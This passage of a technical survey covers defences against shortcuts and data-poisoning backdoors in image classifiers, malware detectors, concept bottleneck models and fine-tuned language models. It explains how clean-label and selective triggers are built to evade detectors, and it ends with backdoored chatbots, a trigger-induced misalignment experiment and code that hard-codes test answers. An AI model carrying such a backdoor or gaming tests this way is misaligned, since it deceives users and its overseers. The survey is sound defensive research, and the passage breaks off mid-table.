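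| Training | Digits with decoys | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| 2017 loss | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise (Avg-Ex) | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD-Ex with 2017 loss | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP-Ex with 2017 loss | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Random noise did poorly on the digits, as the linear example would suggest, since half of each image was disallowed. It helped on the plants, perhaps because the shortcuts in those backgrounds were fragile enough for noise to destroy.

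The large gain from combining the methods on the digits seems to come from their different weaknesses. With the 2017 loss alone, the network responded very little to the decoy but also only weakly to the digit. With IBP-Ex alone, it responded strongly to the digit but still substantially to the decoy. The combined network responded weakly to the decoy relative to both.

The gain was much smaller on the other two datasets, and on the plant dataset PGD-Ex alone did slightly better than the combination. The plant test was fairly easy because Heo and colleagues replaced every test background with a constant colour. When they added strong noise to the backgrounds instead, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% with ordinary training, 34.8% with the 2017 loss and 50.8% with PGD-Ex and the 2017 loss combined.

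A test on the skin images is more informative about backdoors. Heo and colleagues took benign images with a coloured patch and painted over the patch. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex and from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex. The results varied by about 17 points between runs, but both networks evidently still used the patch, even though the masks had covered it in training. Painting over a patch can change its pixels greatly, and Heo and colleagues suggest that PGD-Ex had found harmful changes but not the most harmful ones.

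The size of the permitted change, $\kappa$, also matters. On the digits, PGD-Ex reached a worst-group accuracy of 13.6% with $\kappa = 0.1$, compared with 51.4% with $\kappa = 3$. A developer who underestimates how far a trigger can change the pixels may therefore get almost no protection. Accuracy fell to 42.6% at $\kappa = 5$, so a larger $\kappa$ is not always better.

The search also slows training. On the skin images, PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, or 7.0 times as long with the 2017 loss added. IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long, or 3.5 times with that loss, but it works well only in small networks.

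Several different digit datasets share the name Decoy-MNIST, so results on them are easy to misread. Heo and colleagues built theirs to be harder after finding that every method did equally well on an earlier one. Ghitu and colleagues used digits with small swatches, on which IBP-Ex alone reached 83.7% and IBP-Ex with the 2017 loss reached 88.1%. The rise from 47.6% to 83.7% for IBP-Ex reflects an easier dataset rather than an improvement in the method. Ghitu and colleagues also found that IBP-Ex got worse quickly when masks were missing.

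### Changing the input or changing the explanation

Dembinsky and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence made the broadest comparison of edited inputs with attribution penalties. They pasted pictures of garments onto small colour photographs and trained networks to name the garment. Each dataset contained one kind of shortcut: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, compared with the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

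They tested four additions to the ordinary loss, all of which used a mask of the garment.

| Objective | What it rewards during training | Effect on accuracy when the shortcut is random |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Naming the garment when the rest of the image is blank | Largest gains, mainly for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds |
| Uncertainty | Giving every class the same probability when the garment is hidden | Rarely an improvement |
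| Invariance | Low attribution outside the garment | Smaller, inconsistent gains |
| Alignment | An attribution map that matches the garment's mask | Smaller, inconsistent gains |

For Uncertainty, they covered the garment with a circle so that the outline of the gap would not reveal its shape.

The attribution objectives raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while the objectives that edited the input raised it by up to 4.8. But the attribution objectives changed the explanation more, raising the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average. A developer who compared attribution maps would therefore probably choose the less effective method. The gains in attribution were clearest for gradient-based attribution methods, like the one used in training, and weaker for methods that measure the effect of changing parts of an image.

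Dembinsky and colleagues also tested reliance directly, using images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut. They subtracted the second accuracy from the first:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{garment only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}.$$

A negative $\Phi$ means the network does better with the shortcut than with the garment. With ordinary training, a convolutional network (ResNet-18) had a negative $\Phi$ for the coloured square even when the square matched the garment only half the time. For backgrounds and colour casts, the network relied mostly on the garment at low correlations and increasingly on the shortcut at high ones. Sufficiency most reliably increased the network's reliance on the garment, mainly for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds.

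The other network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, showed the same general pattern. It did better than ResNet-18 without guidance, so the objectives had less to improve. The benefits of the four objectives did not reliably add up when all four were combined, but Dembinsky and colleagues had tuned each one separately, and tuning them together might have worked better.

The reported gains may exceed what a developer could achieve in practice, because Dembinsky and colleagues tuned each objective on images with a randomized shortcut, which a developer can make only if they already know the shortcut. On test images where the shortcut still worked, guidance often lowered accuracy. On data without a shortcut, the objectives brought no notable improvement.

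### Why masks miss a colour cast

Sufficiency helped less with colour casts because the cast also covers the garment. If $c_y$ is the tint that goes with label $y$, blanking everything outside the garment gives

$$(1-m)\odot(x+c_y) + m\odot b.$$

The term $(1-m)\odot c_y$ is still in the image. The input is now a tinted garment on a plain background, and the tint still predicts the label. Training on such copies further reinforces the network's use of the shortcut. PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex would have the same problem, since they leave the allowed pixels unchanged.

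The patterns that attackers add to whole classes of images often cover the allowed region too, so the developer has to edit a property of the garment's pixels to remove them. In this dataset, converting images to greyscale and standardizing their brightness might remove most of the cast without losing much useful information, because the garments were grey to begin with. A traffic-sign reader that did this would lose the colour of the signs.

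Attribution penalties became more competitive with Sufficiency on colour casts, but their gains were still small and inconsistent. This is expected because their masks also treat the garment's tinted pixels as allowed.

### Letting a network choose the evidence

Drawing masks takes work, so a developer might prefer to let a second network choose the relevant part of each input. In text classification, researchers call this rationalization. A selector picks a few words from a review, and a predictor receives only those words. Training adjusts both to make the predictor as accurate as possible. The other words can still affect the answer, because the selector reads them when deciding which words to pass on.

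They can, because the selector reads the whole review. In Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, one example is a positive beer review from which the selector picked only a full stop. Suppose that every review contains both full stops and commas, and the selector picks a full stop from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones. The predictor can then classify every review correctly from punctuation alone. If $Z$ is the selected text, $Y$ the label and $g$ the selector, then

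$$P(Y=\text{positive}\mid Z=\text{full stop}) = 0.5,$$

$$P(Y=\text{positive}\mid Z=\text{full stop},\,g) = 1.$$

The first line describes the reviews, half of which are positive, and the second describes what the predictor receives. The selector has created a spurious correlation in clean data.

Liu and colleagues investigated this with a selector that picked a random 10% of each review. The predictor classified these snippets with about 95% accuracy on the training data, but did not reach that accuracy on validation data. A separate classifier, trained on full reviews, was only about 58% accurate on the same snippets, which suggests that the snippets contained little information about sentiment. Because they were picked at random, not to signal the label, much of the predictor's success was probably memorization, so the experiment is weak evidence that selectors signal labels.

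Their next experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a second, adversarial selector to find words in each review that would make the predictor give the wrong label, and it succeeded very often against ordinary rationalization. They then trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability on those words. The adversarial selector's success rate fell to around 50%, roughly chance. The original selector's output also better matched the passages that people had marked. On reviews of a beer's appearance, with about 10% of the text selected, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 48.8 to 57.8.

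A learned selector is a poor substitute for a developer's knowledge if an attacker has poisoned the data. Training rewards the selector for finding the most predictive words, so if "mb" always accompanies a positive label, training rewards selecting "mb". The correction by Liu and colleagues isn't aimed at this problem, because it targets patterns that are unrelated to the label in the original data, and a planted string is related to it. A person who reads the selections might still notice the string.

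Attackers can also manipulate the selections after training. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes word sequences that can be inserted into any text to change what the selector picks without changing the predicted label. The attack assumes full access to the trained model. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) covers selectors trained with and without human-marked passages, but its attacks insert misleading sentences only at test time, so it doesn't show how the selectors respond to poisoned training data.

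For images, a developer can use a segmentation network trained on other data. An attacker who poisons only the developer's dataset cannot influence that network's training. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses the Segment Anything Model to divide an image into regions without any information about what a trigger looks like, then uses the regions to detect and remove triggers. The regions may be objects, parts of objects or unusual patterns, so the model might separate a yellow square from the sign beneath it. To use the regions for foreground-only training, someone would still have to decide which ones are allowed.

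### From decoys to rare triggers

Nobody appears to have tested foreground-only training, PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex on a training set with a rare planted trigger. In the benchmarks above, the decoys appear in most or all training examples, and the experimenters use the same ones against every defence. An attacker may put a trigger in only 1% of the examples and can choose it with the defence in mind.

A rare trigger could be harder to suppress. A coloured square that matches the garment in 95% of images has counterexamples in the other 5%, but a trigger that always comes with the attacker's label has none. Sufficiency adds blanked copies to the ordinary images, so a network could learn to recognize garments from the copies and still respond to the trigger in the originals.

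PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex should be less sensitive to rarity if their masks cover the trigger's location on clean images. They train the model to keep labeling a photograph of a stop sign "stop" under any change to the disallowed region, which may include adding the trigger. Training on the 99% of images that are clean then counteracts the backdoor. This holds only if $\kappa$ is large enough to include the trigger and, for PGD-Ex, if the search finds it. The prediction is based on the training objective, and no experiment has confirmed it.

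The share of poisoned examples affects other defences, and not always in the same direction. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, reports that fine-tuning can greatly weaken a backdoor when the share is high enough. A higher share probably makes a backdoor harder to remove by deleting suspicious neurons, because more neurons take part in it. A result with decoys in every image therefore can't be assumed to hold for a trigger in 1% of them.

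The closest experiments on poisoned data edit images without a developer's mask. CutMix replaces a rectangle in one training image with a piece of another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area. This can cut out a trigger or move the trigger into an image with a different label. In *DP-InstaHide* (2021), CutMix reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 14.1% when every image of the target class had a patch, with little effect on clean accuracy. When only 10% of the class had the patch, about 1% of the whole dataset, the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time without a defence, and CutMix was again very effective.

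A similar test in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) gave a smaller reduction in attack success, from 100% to 36%, with four-by-four-pixel patches. Mixup, which averages two whole images and their labels, did not help there. The patch remains visible in the averaged image, so the network can still associate it with the attacker's label. In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023), a variant of CutMix also kept attack success low in networks that learn from unlabelled images, when 0.5% or 1% of the data contained triggers.

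Blanking random squares was less reliable. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tested whether Cutout, which blanked one 3×3-pixel square per image, could erase existing backdoors. Attack success fell from 100% to 28.2% for the trigger from *BadNets* and to 50.2% for another. The paper's explanation is that such edits help only when the altered images resemble the trigger.

A developer can also replace every training image with a new version made by an image generator, as *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data* (2023) proposes, in the hope that triggers will not survive. This needs no mask, but it relies on the generator to keep what matters for the label and drop the rest. With a mask, the developer could make that choice and concentrate the editing on the disallowed region rather than the sign.

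## Building the restriction into the model

Attribution penalties and edited training images discourage a network from using a trigger, but the network can still learn it. A developer can instead choose a type of model that cannot represent the unwanted dependence, whatever the training data contain. In a monotone malware detector, adding features to a program can never make it look safer. A concept bottleneck model bases its decision only on a list of named properties.

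### Backdoors in malware detectors

NIST uses malware detectors to illustrate clean-label poisoning because outsiders can submit training files but cannot choose their labels. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) added a combination of harmless-looking features to benign files. Detectors trained on these files learned to associate the combination with benign software and often failed to flag malware that contained it.

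| Files and detector | Poisoned share of training data | Features in the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs, decision trees | 1% | 8 | 97.2% |
| Windows programs, neural network | 1% | 32 | 94.9% |
| Windows programs, decision trees, realistic changes only | 1% | 17 | 44.2% |
| PDF files, random forest | 1.5% | 30 | 78.9% |
| Android apps, linear model | 2% | 30 | 57.1% |

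The first two rows are for an attacker who can set any of the 2,351 features that the detector reads. The third is for an attacker who can set only the 17 that the researchers' own software could change in real Windows programs. Accuracy on files without the trigger hardly changed in any of these attacks.

Severi and colleagues tried three defences that filter the training data. The best was an isolation forest, which looks for unusual examples. When the trigger combined values that rarely occur together, it found all 6,000 poisoned Windows files but also discarded between 11,000 and 15,500 clean ones. When the trigger copied a combination already common in benign software, it found only about 200 of the 6,000. This stealthier trigger was also weaker, succeeding about 16% of the time when limited to the 17 realistic features. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026)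 examines the same trade-off between effectiveness and detectability.

A defender can also inspect the finished malware detector with MNTD, a classifier trained to distinguish clean models from models with backdoors. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that MNTD could recognize the stealthiest version of the earlier attack with an AUC of 0.919. They reasoned that malware authors have little interest in protecting anyone else's malware, so they designed a selective backdoor. Its trigger works only in combination with characteristics shared by the attacker's own malware family, so the malware detector still flags other malware that carries the trigger.

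The evaluation of the selective backdoor used 149,534 Android apps, including malware from 400 families. MNTD did not detect the backdoor, and neither did three other defences, one examining individual inputs, one the training data and one the finished model. Building the trigger into working apps made the backdoor slightly easier to detect, but MNTD still missed it.

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) had more success by repairing the detector after training. It uses clean data to identify neurons that probably belong to the backdoor, then fine-tunes the network while reversing the usual weight updates for those neurons. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it cut attack success from 100% to almost zero. The paper tests the method against both the original attack and the selective one. The method works only on neural networks and needs data that the attacker has not touched,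 which a security company may well have from its own trusted sources.

### Scores that can only rise

The Android triggers in both studies only add features to an app. Adding a permission or a piece of code to a malicious app doesn't make the app harmless, and a developer can build this knowledge into the detector. Let $S$ be the set of features in one program, and let $S'$ contain all of them and possibly more. A detector with malice score $f$ is monotone if

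$$S \subseteq S' \;\Rightarrow\; f(S) \le f(S').$$

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a program's features and flags any program that scores above 2. A piece of malware scores 3. The attacker has poisoned the training data with benign files that contain a trigger, so an unconstrained detector has learned a weight of −4 for the trigger. Adding the trigger to the malware lowers its score to −1, and it passes as benign.

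A monotone detector of this kind has no negative weights. Training on the same files can lower the trigger's weight only to zero, so adding the trigger can't bring the malware's score below 3. The poisoned files might still lower the weights of the malware's other features, but then the malware would score lower even without the trigger.

This protection is weaker than removing the trigger from the input, because the trigger can still raise the score. If $T(x,Z)$ is the program $x$ with trigger $Z$ added, the guarantee is only that

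$$f(T(x,Z)) \ge f(x).$$

This is enough to make the trigger useless to an attacker who wants malware to pass. The inequality holds whatever other features the program has, so it also rules out a selective backdoor whose trigger only adds features.

A developer can verify the constraint in a finished model. For a linear detector, this only requires checking that no weight is negative. The guarantee can therefore hold even if an attacker controls training, as long as the developer knows the model's structure and extracts the features from each program independently.

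### What the constraint costs

A monotone detector cannot treat any feature as evidence that a program is safe. If benign software differs from malware mainly by having features that malware lacks, the detector will confuse the two. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured this effect on 224,965 Android apps. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. In a separate test, five kinds of attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app.

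| Type of detector | F1 score, unconstrained | F1 score, monotone | Evasion by the strongest attack, unconstrained | Evasion, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

MalSets, the researchers' own design, loses about a fifth of its F1 score, while the ordinary neural network loses almost two thirds. It constrains less of the model. A text encoder and a small network turn each feature $s$ into a list of numbers, $\phi_1(s), \phi_2(s), \ldots$, and the detector keeps only the largest value in each position:

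$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S), \quad w_j \ge 0.$$

If one malicious feature produces a value of 0.9 in some position, adding other features cannot lower the maximum there below 0.9. Only the final weights $w_j$ have to be non-negative, so the network that computes $\phi$ can be trained freely. An ordinary network, by contrast, adds up contributions from its input features, so a benign feature can cancel a malicious one in the first layer. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of such a network, the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

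The text encoder helps because it lets MalSets process a new string by its resemblance to known ones. In this collection, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. The other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 strings and ignore all others.

A developer has to decide whether the protection justifies the lower score. MalSets with the constraint still scored slightly higher than the ordinary neural network without it. But MalSets without the constraint scored nearly ten points higher still, so an organization that rarely faces deliberate evasion might catch more malware by leaving it out.

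### Which features qualify

Constraining the detector is not enough if the attacker can lower a feature's value by adding material. Suppose one feature is the share of a certain character in a program's text. If that character makes up 20 of a program's 100 characters, adding 100 other characters lowers the share from 20% to 10%, but the count stays at 20.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, turned this into a general condition. They write $P \preceq P'$ if the attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$ using the changes available. Let $\phi$ now stand for the whole step that converts a program into a list of feature values. A detector is robust to those changes if

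$$P \preceq P' \Rightarrow \phi(P) \le \phi(P') \qquad\text{and}\qquad u \le v \Rightarrow f(u) \le f(v).$$

The first condition means that the attacker's changes can never lower a feature, and the second means that raising features can never lower the score. They also proved a converse, that any detector robust to a set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. Requiring a monotone form therefore rules out no robust detector in principle, but the developer has to find those features.

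The researchers chose by hand 40 features that are difficult to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections in a Windows program and the number of functions it imports. They compared these with the much larger EMBER feature set, which includes histograms. For each detector, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs it had detected.

| Detector | AUC, 40 features | Malware still caught, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Malware still caught, EMBER |
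|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On the EMBER features, the monotone detectors were no safer than the unconstrained ones, because the attacks could lower some of the features. On the 40 chosen features, the constraint reduced the AUC by 16 to 21 points and prevented almost no additional evasion. Based on these results alone, a developer might choose features carefully and skip the constraint.

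Poisoned training data could change that choice. All of these attacks happened after training on unpoisoned data, so no attacker had trained the unconstrained detectors to treat an added feature as a sign of safety. A clean-label attack plants that association in the training data, and the choice of features alone does not prevent an unconstrained detector from learning it. When both conditions hold, the guarantee applies to any weights that satisfy the constraint, including weights learned from poisoned data.

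Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn suitable features automatically. An attacker may replace one system call, CreateFile, with the equivalent CreateFileEx. This lowers one count and raises the other but leaves their sum unchanged, so a monotone detector can safely use the sum. Their system learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It reached an AUC of 93.0% on the EMBER features and detected 96.0% of the altered malware. It offers no guarantee against kinds of change that are missing from the examples. An attacker who could tamper with the examples might also influence which combinations it learns.

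### Poisoning a monotone detector

An attacker can still use a missing feature as the trigger. Suppose almost every program uses a certain library. Poisoned data might lead a monotone detector to give the library a weight of 2 and to subtract 2 from every score. Programs with the library then score the same as before. Malware without the library that used to score 3 now scores 1 and passes as benign. The detector is still monotone, because adding the library raises the score.

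How easily attackers can use such triggers depends on the software. Herzog and colleagues do not test removing or disguising features, and they describe removing malicious features from working malware as an open problem. Severi and colleagues' Windows triggers set features to fixed values, which can require lowering some of them. Their software failed to alter about a quarter to a third of the programs, and over 90% of those programs were already larger than the file size set by the trigger. The difficulty of reducing some features therefore hinders attackers in practice, and the guarantee also depends on it.

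Monotonicity also creates a weakness that ordinary detectors lack. If a program with many features is labeled benign in the training data, fitting that label pushes the detector toward low scores for every program whose features are a subset of them. Suppose the training data contain 100 examples of malware with features $a$ and $b$. An attacker submits 20 harmless programs with features $a$, $b$ and $c$, which the antivirus engines correctly label benign.

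An unconstrained detector can use $c$ to separate the two groups and still give the malware a 100% probability of being malicious. A monotone detector must rate programs with $a$, $b$ and $c$ at least as dangerous as programs with $a$ and $b$ alone. If no other data bear on these features, its best fit gives all 120 programs the same probability, $100/120$ or about 83%, so it still flags the malware. With only 10 examples of the malware, the shared probability falls to $10/30$, or 33%, and the malware gets through even without a trigger.

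| Malware examples in training | Harmless programs added | Probability of malice given to the malware, unconstrained | Probability, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100% | 83% |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 33% |

This attack would suit the author of a new or rare malware family. It requires harmless programs that contain every feature the detector can see in the malware, and such programs may be less unusual than they sound. Herzog and colleagues found that benign apps can match or exceed the score of 32% of malware in this way when a monotone detector reads the fixed list of 10,000 features. The figure falls to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% when the detector reads every string. Describing each program in more detail therefore makes this poisoning harder. *RAMP* (2026) cites evidence that poisoning benign files that resemble malware also strengthens backdoors in ordinary detectors.

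Finally, an attacker can still push the score in the permitted direction, just as the rule that asthma may only raise a patient's predicted risk doesn't stop an attacker from raising it. Someone could poison a detector's training data so that it flags a competitor's software, much as Huang and colleagues made safety classifiers reject harmless JSON requests.

No one seems to have published a test of a monotone malware detector on deliberately poisoned training data. Herzog and colleagues came closest when they included malware modified by an attacker in the monthly retraining. The monotone detectors' scores did not change, presumably because the attacker found no addition that lowered a score and so left the malware as it was. The researchers acknowledge that monotonicity does not prevent poisoning, and they leave the study of malicious features in benign samples to future work.

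### Deciding through named concepts

Monotonicity suits tasks where features have a known direction. For photographs, a developer can instead name the properties that should determine the answer. A concept bottleneck model first predicts these properties, called concepts, and then predicts the label from the concepts alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

For a photograph $x$ of a bird, $\hat c$ might record a short beak and white wings, and $\hat y$ is the species. This resembles the ideal model $h(r(x))$, in which $r$ extracts the allowed features and discards the rest. But here training determines both $g$ and $f$, so an attacker who can alter the training data can influence either.

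*Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes CAT, a concept-level attack on $f$. The attacker changes some of the concept values recorded for a small share of training images and relabels those images as a chosen class. The model learns to predict that class whenever the altered values occur together. The altered concepts are all on the developer's own list, so the shortcut uses only allowed features. In a stronger version, CAT+, the attacker chooses the concepts and their values more carefully.

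Even a list of reasonable concepts leaves room for many such combinations. The bird dataset in these experiments has 11,788 images and 116 concepts, each either present or absent. That allows $2^{116}$ combinations (about $8 \times 10^{34}$), so almost none of them appear in genuine data, where they could counteract what the attacker teaches the model.

With 5% of the training images poisoned and 20 concepts in the trigger, CAT succeeded 44.7% of the time on the birds and CAT+ succeeded 89.7% of the time. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, with 17 of 85 concepts in the trigger, the rates were 48.2% and 63.8%. Accuracy on unaltered birds fell from 81.7% to about 78%, a drop a careful developer might notice.

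These rates probably overstate the practical danger. As defined, the attack puts the trigger in the concept values, not in the photograph. An attacker who can only submit photographs would need one for which $g$ outputs all 20 trigger values, and that photograph might have to show a different bird. Changing 20 of 116 concept values might also change the answer of a model without a backdoor, and the main results don't include that comparison.

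The bottleneck can nevertheless help against other attacks. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) tested models with and without a bottleneck against changes made after training. The bottleneck made models more robust to small changes in an image generator's internal representation, but less robust to changes in the concepts themselves.

### Splitting the concepts and voting

In *Guarding the Gate*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed ConceptGuard, a defence against their own earlier attack. ConceptGuard groups the concepts by the similarity of their descriptions, so concepts about wings might form one group and concepts about beaks another. It trains a separate classifier on each group, and the classifiers vote on the label. If all the trigger concepts fall into one group, the backdoor can directly control only one vote. If they are spread over several groups, each classifier receives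 only part of the trigger.

| Dataset and attack | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, CAT | 44.7% | 11.6% |
| Birds, CAT+ | 89.7% | 17.2% |
| Animals, CAT | 48.2% | 13.7% |
| Animals, CAT+ | 63.8% | 9.2% |

The bird model used four groups of concepts and the animal model used six. Splitting the concepts did not reduce accuracy. On unpoisoned bird data, the individual classifiers averaged 78.8%, but their vote reached 83.0%, slightly above the 81.7% of a single model that used all the concepts.

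The results depend heavily on the grouping. With four groups instead of six, CAT succeeded on the animals 48.8% of the time, at least as often as without the defence. With five groups, CAT+ succeeded 67.5% of the time, more often than without it. With ten groups, both attacks had low success rates on both datasets, but the defence required more computation. Developers don't know the trigger, so they can't tell which grouping will break it up.

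ConceptGuard also comes with a theorem. Let $N_y$ be the number of votes for the winning class $y$, and $N_l$ the number for another class $l$. The answer stays the same if the number of trigger concepts is at most

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{2}\Big(N_y - \max_{l \ne y}\big(N_l + \mathbb{1}[y > l]\big)\Big).$$

Each trigger concept belongs to one group, so it can corrupt at most one classifier. A corrupted classifier can switch its vote from the winner to a rival, which narrows the gap by two. The term $\mathbb{1}[y>l]$ is 1 if $y$ has a higher class number than $l$ and 0 otherwise. It accounts for ties, which go to the lower number.

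Even when all four bird classifiers agree, the theorem covers triggers of at most two concepts, or one if a tie would go to the rival. With six classifiers it covers at most three. The experiments used triggers of 20 and 17 concepts, so the low success rates in the table are experimental results that the theorem does not guarantee. An attacker who knew the groups might control the vote by picking one concept from each of three bird groups.

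The theorem also assumes that poisoning doesn't affect classifiers without a trigger concept. In CAT, though, the attacker changes labels as well as concepts, and every classifier trains on those labels. The attack reduced all four bird classifiers' accuracy on clean images by 4 to 6 percentage points. The theorem can still hold if the classifiers are compared with ones trained on the same wrong labels but without the trigger. It then guarantees that the trigger doesn't change the answer, but not that a cleanly trained model would give the same answer. A clean-label attack would avoid this complication because its labels are correct.

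If a developer knows how the concepts define the classes, it is simpler to write $f$ by hand. A traffic-sign reader could classify a sign as "stop" if it is octagonal and bears the word STOP, and no poisoned label could change that rule. Bird species are harder because individuals vary and photographs hide some of the relevant parts, but a field guide could supply much of the table. The network $g$ would still need trustworthy concept annotations. An attacker who marks "octagonal" as absent in every training photograph with a yellow square could teach $g$ the original shortcut, and the handwritten rule would then receive incorrect concept predictions.

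## Describing the unwanted pattern when fine-tuning language models

A list of concepts suits a task with a fixed set of answers, but a chatbot writes free text on any subject. Feature masks are no better suited to chatbots. Suppose an attacker alters a chatbot's training conversations so that every answer about one phone maker is flattering. The trigger is the subject, which a user can raise by mentioning the company's name, products or founder. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes backdoors like this, which activate when a request's meaning matches the attacker's chosen topic. If the developer masked the name, products and founder, the chatbot could no longer answer questions about the company. A mask also marks only parts of the input, so it can't mark the flattery in the answer.

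The developer can describe the unwanted pattern in a sentence, and inoculation prompting uses that description during training. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes the model on the unchanged answers, and omits the instruction once the model is deployed.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two teams introduced the method in October 2025, and both called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained one copy with the prompt "You always respond in Spanish." It then answered in all-caps English 75% of the time with one neutral test prompt and 35% with another, although it had seen no English answers during fine-tuning. A copy trained with a prompt about capitals answered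 in ordinary Spanish at least 96% of the time.

Both teams think the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. If it already makes the model answer in Spanish, Spanish answers are no surprise and training has less reason to change the model's general habits. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put this into a formula. Let $b_0$ be how often the model shows the behaviour before training, $b_s$ how often it does so when given the instruction, and $b^*$ how often the training answers show it. Training with the instruction raises the rate under that instruction from $b_s$ to $b^*$. If a share $k$ of this change carries over to prompts without the instruction, the rate there becomes

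$$a = b_0 + k\,(b^* - b_s).$$

Suppose a model flatters 5% of the time before fine-tuning, 90% of the training answers are flattering, and $k = 1$. Ordinary training raises the rate to 90%. If the training prompts include an instruction that already made the model flatter 80% of the time before fine-tuning, the rate without the instruction rises only to 15%. An instruction that asks for something else leaves $b_s$ at 5%, so the rate still rises to 90%.

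A model trained with the right instruction flatters 90% of the time when it receives that instruction and 15% of the time when it doesn't. A value of $k$ below 1 would strengthen this dependence on the instruction, but it would also make the model less likely to show wanted behaviour without the instruction. In 32 measurements on one model, Wichers and colleagues found $k$ consistently close to 1.

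The formula doesn't explain every result. Wichers and colleagues trained another model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. None of their instructions made the untrained model cheat this way, so $b_s$ equalled $b_0$ and the formula predicts no benefit at $k = 1$. Training with these instructions still reduced the cheating, and by much more than unrelated instructions did.

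Tan and colleagues found that an instruction can also work through an association the model has just learned. They taught a model to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." As Bob, it continued to answer in Spanish. When they skipped the first stage, the same prompt gave no protection, and the model answered in German as Bob too.

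### The ambiance shortcut

Wichers and colleagues also tested the method on a shortcut in restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open language model, to rate each review's sentiment from 0 to 4. Tags beside each review listed its topics, such as food or ambiance. The researchers selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated 0, 1 or 2. They reversed the correlation in the test reviews, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

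The instruction added during training was a plain description of the shortcut, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of six instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and even the worst helped substantially. A warning added only at test time made little difference.

For comparison, the researchers used nearly the same sentence with "food" or "shoe size" in place of "ambiance". These instructions worked much less well, so the benefit came mainly from naming the right feature rather than adding a sentence to the prompt.

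Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction made the untrained model rely on ambiance. This predicted how well the instruction worked in training, with a correlation of 0.90. In three other tasks, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. The correlations included neutral and irrelevant instructions, which should score low on both measures, so they are less useful for choosing between two reasonable descriptions. A developer can still use the measurement to discard poor candidates without a training run, but only if they can measure the unwanted behaviour, which is usually impossible for an unknown backdoor.

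### Blocking an unknown trigger

Tan and colleagues tested whether a vague description could cover a trigger that the developer has never seen. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 secure ones. The requests for the insecure programs contained a special string of characters. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Here, the string came to trigger such answers.

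The researchers then added one of five instructions to every training example, so the developer would not need to know which examples were poisoned.

| Trigger named in the instruction | Behaviour named in the instruction | Misaligned answers when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| The exact string | Malicious and evil | Greatly reduced |
| "An unusual token" | Malicious and evil | Greatly reduced |
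| "An unusual token" | Unusual | Greatly reduced |
| None | Malicious and evil | Reduced much less |
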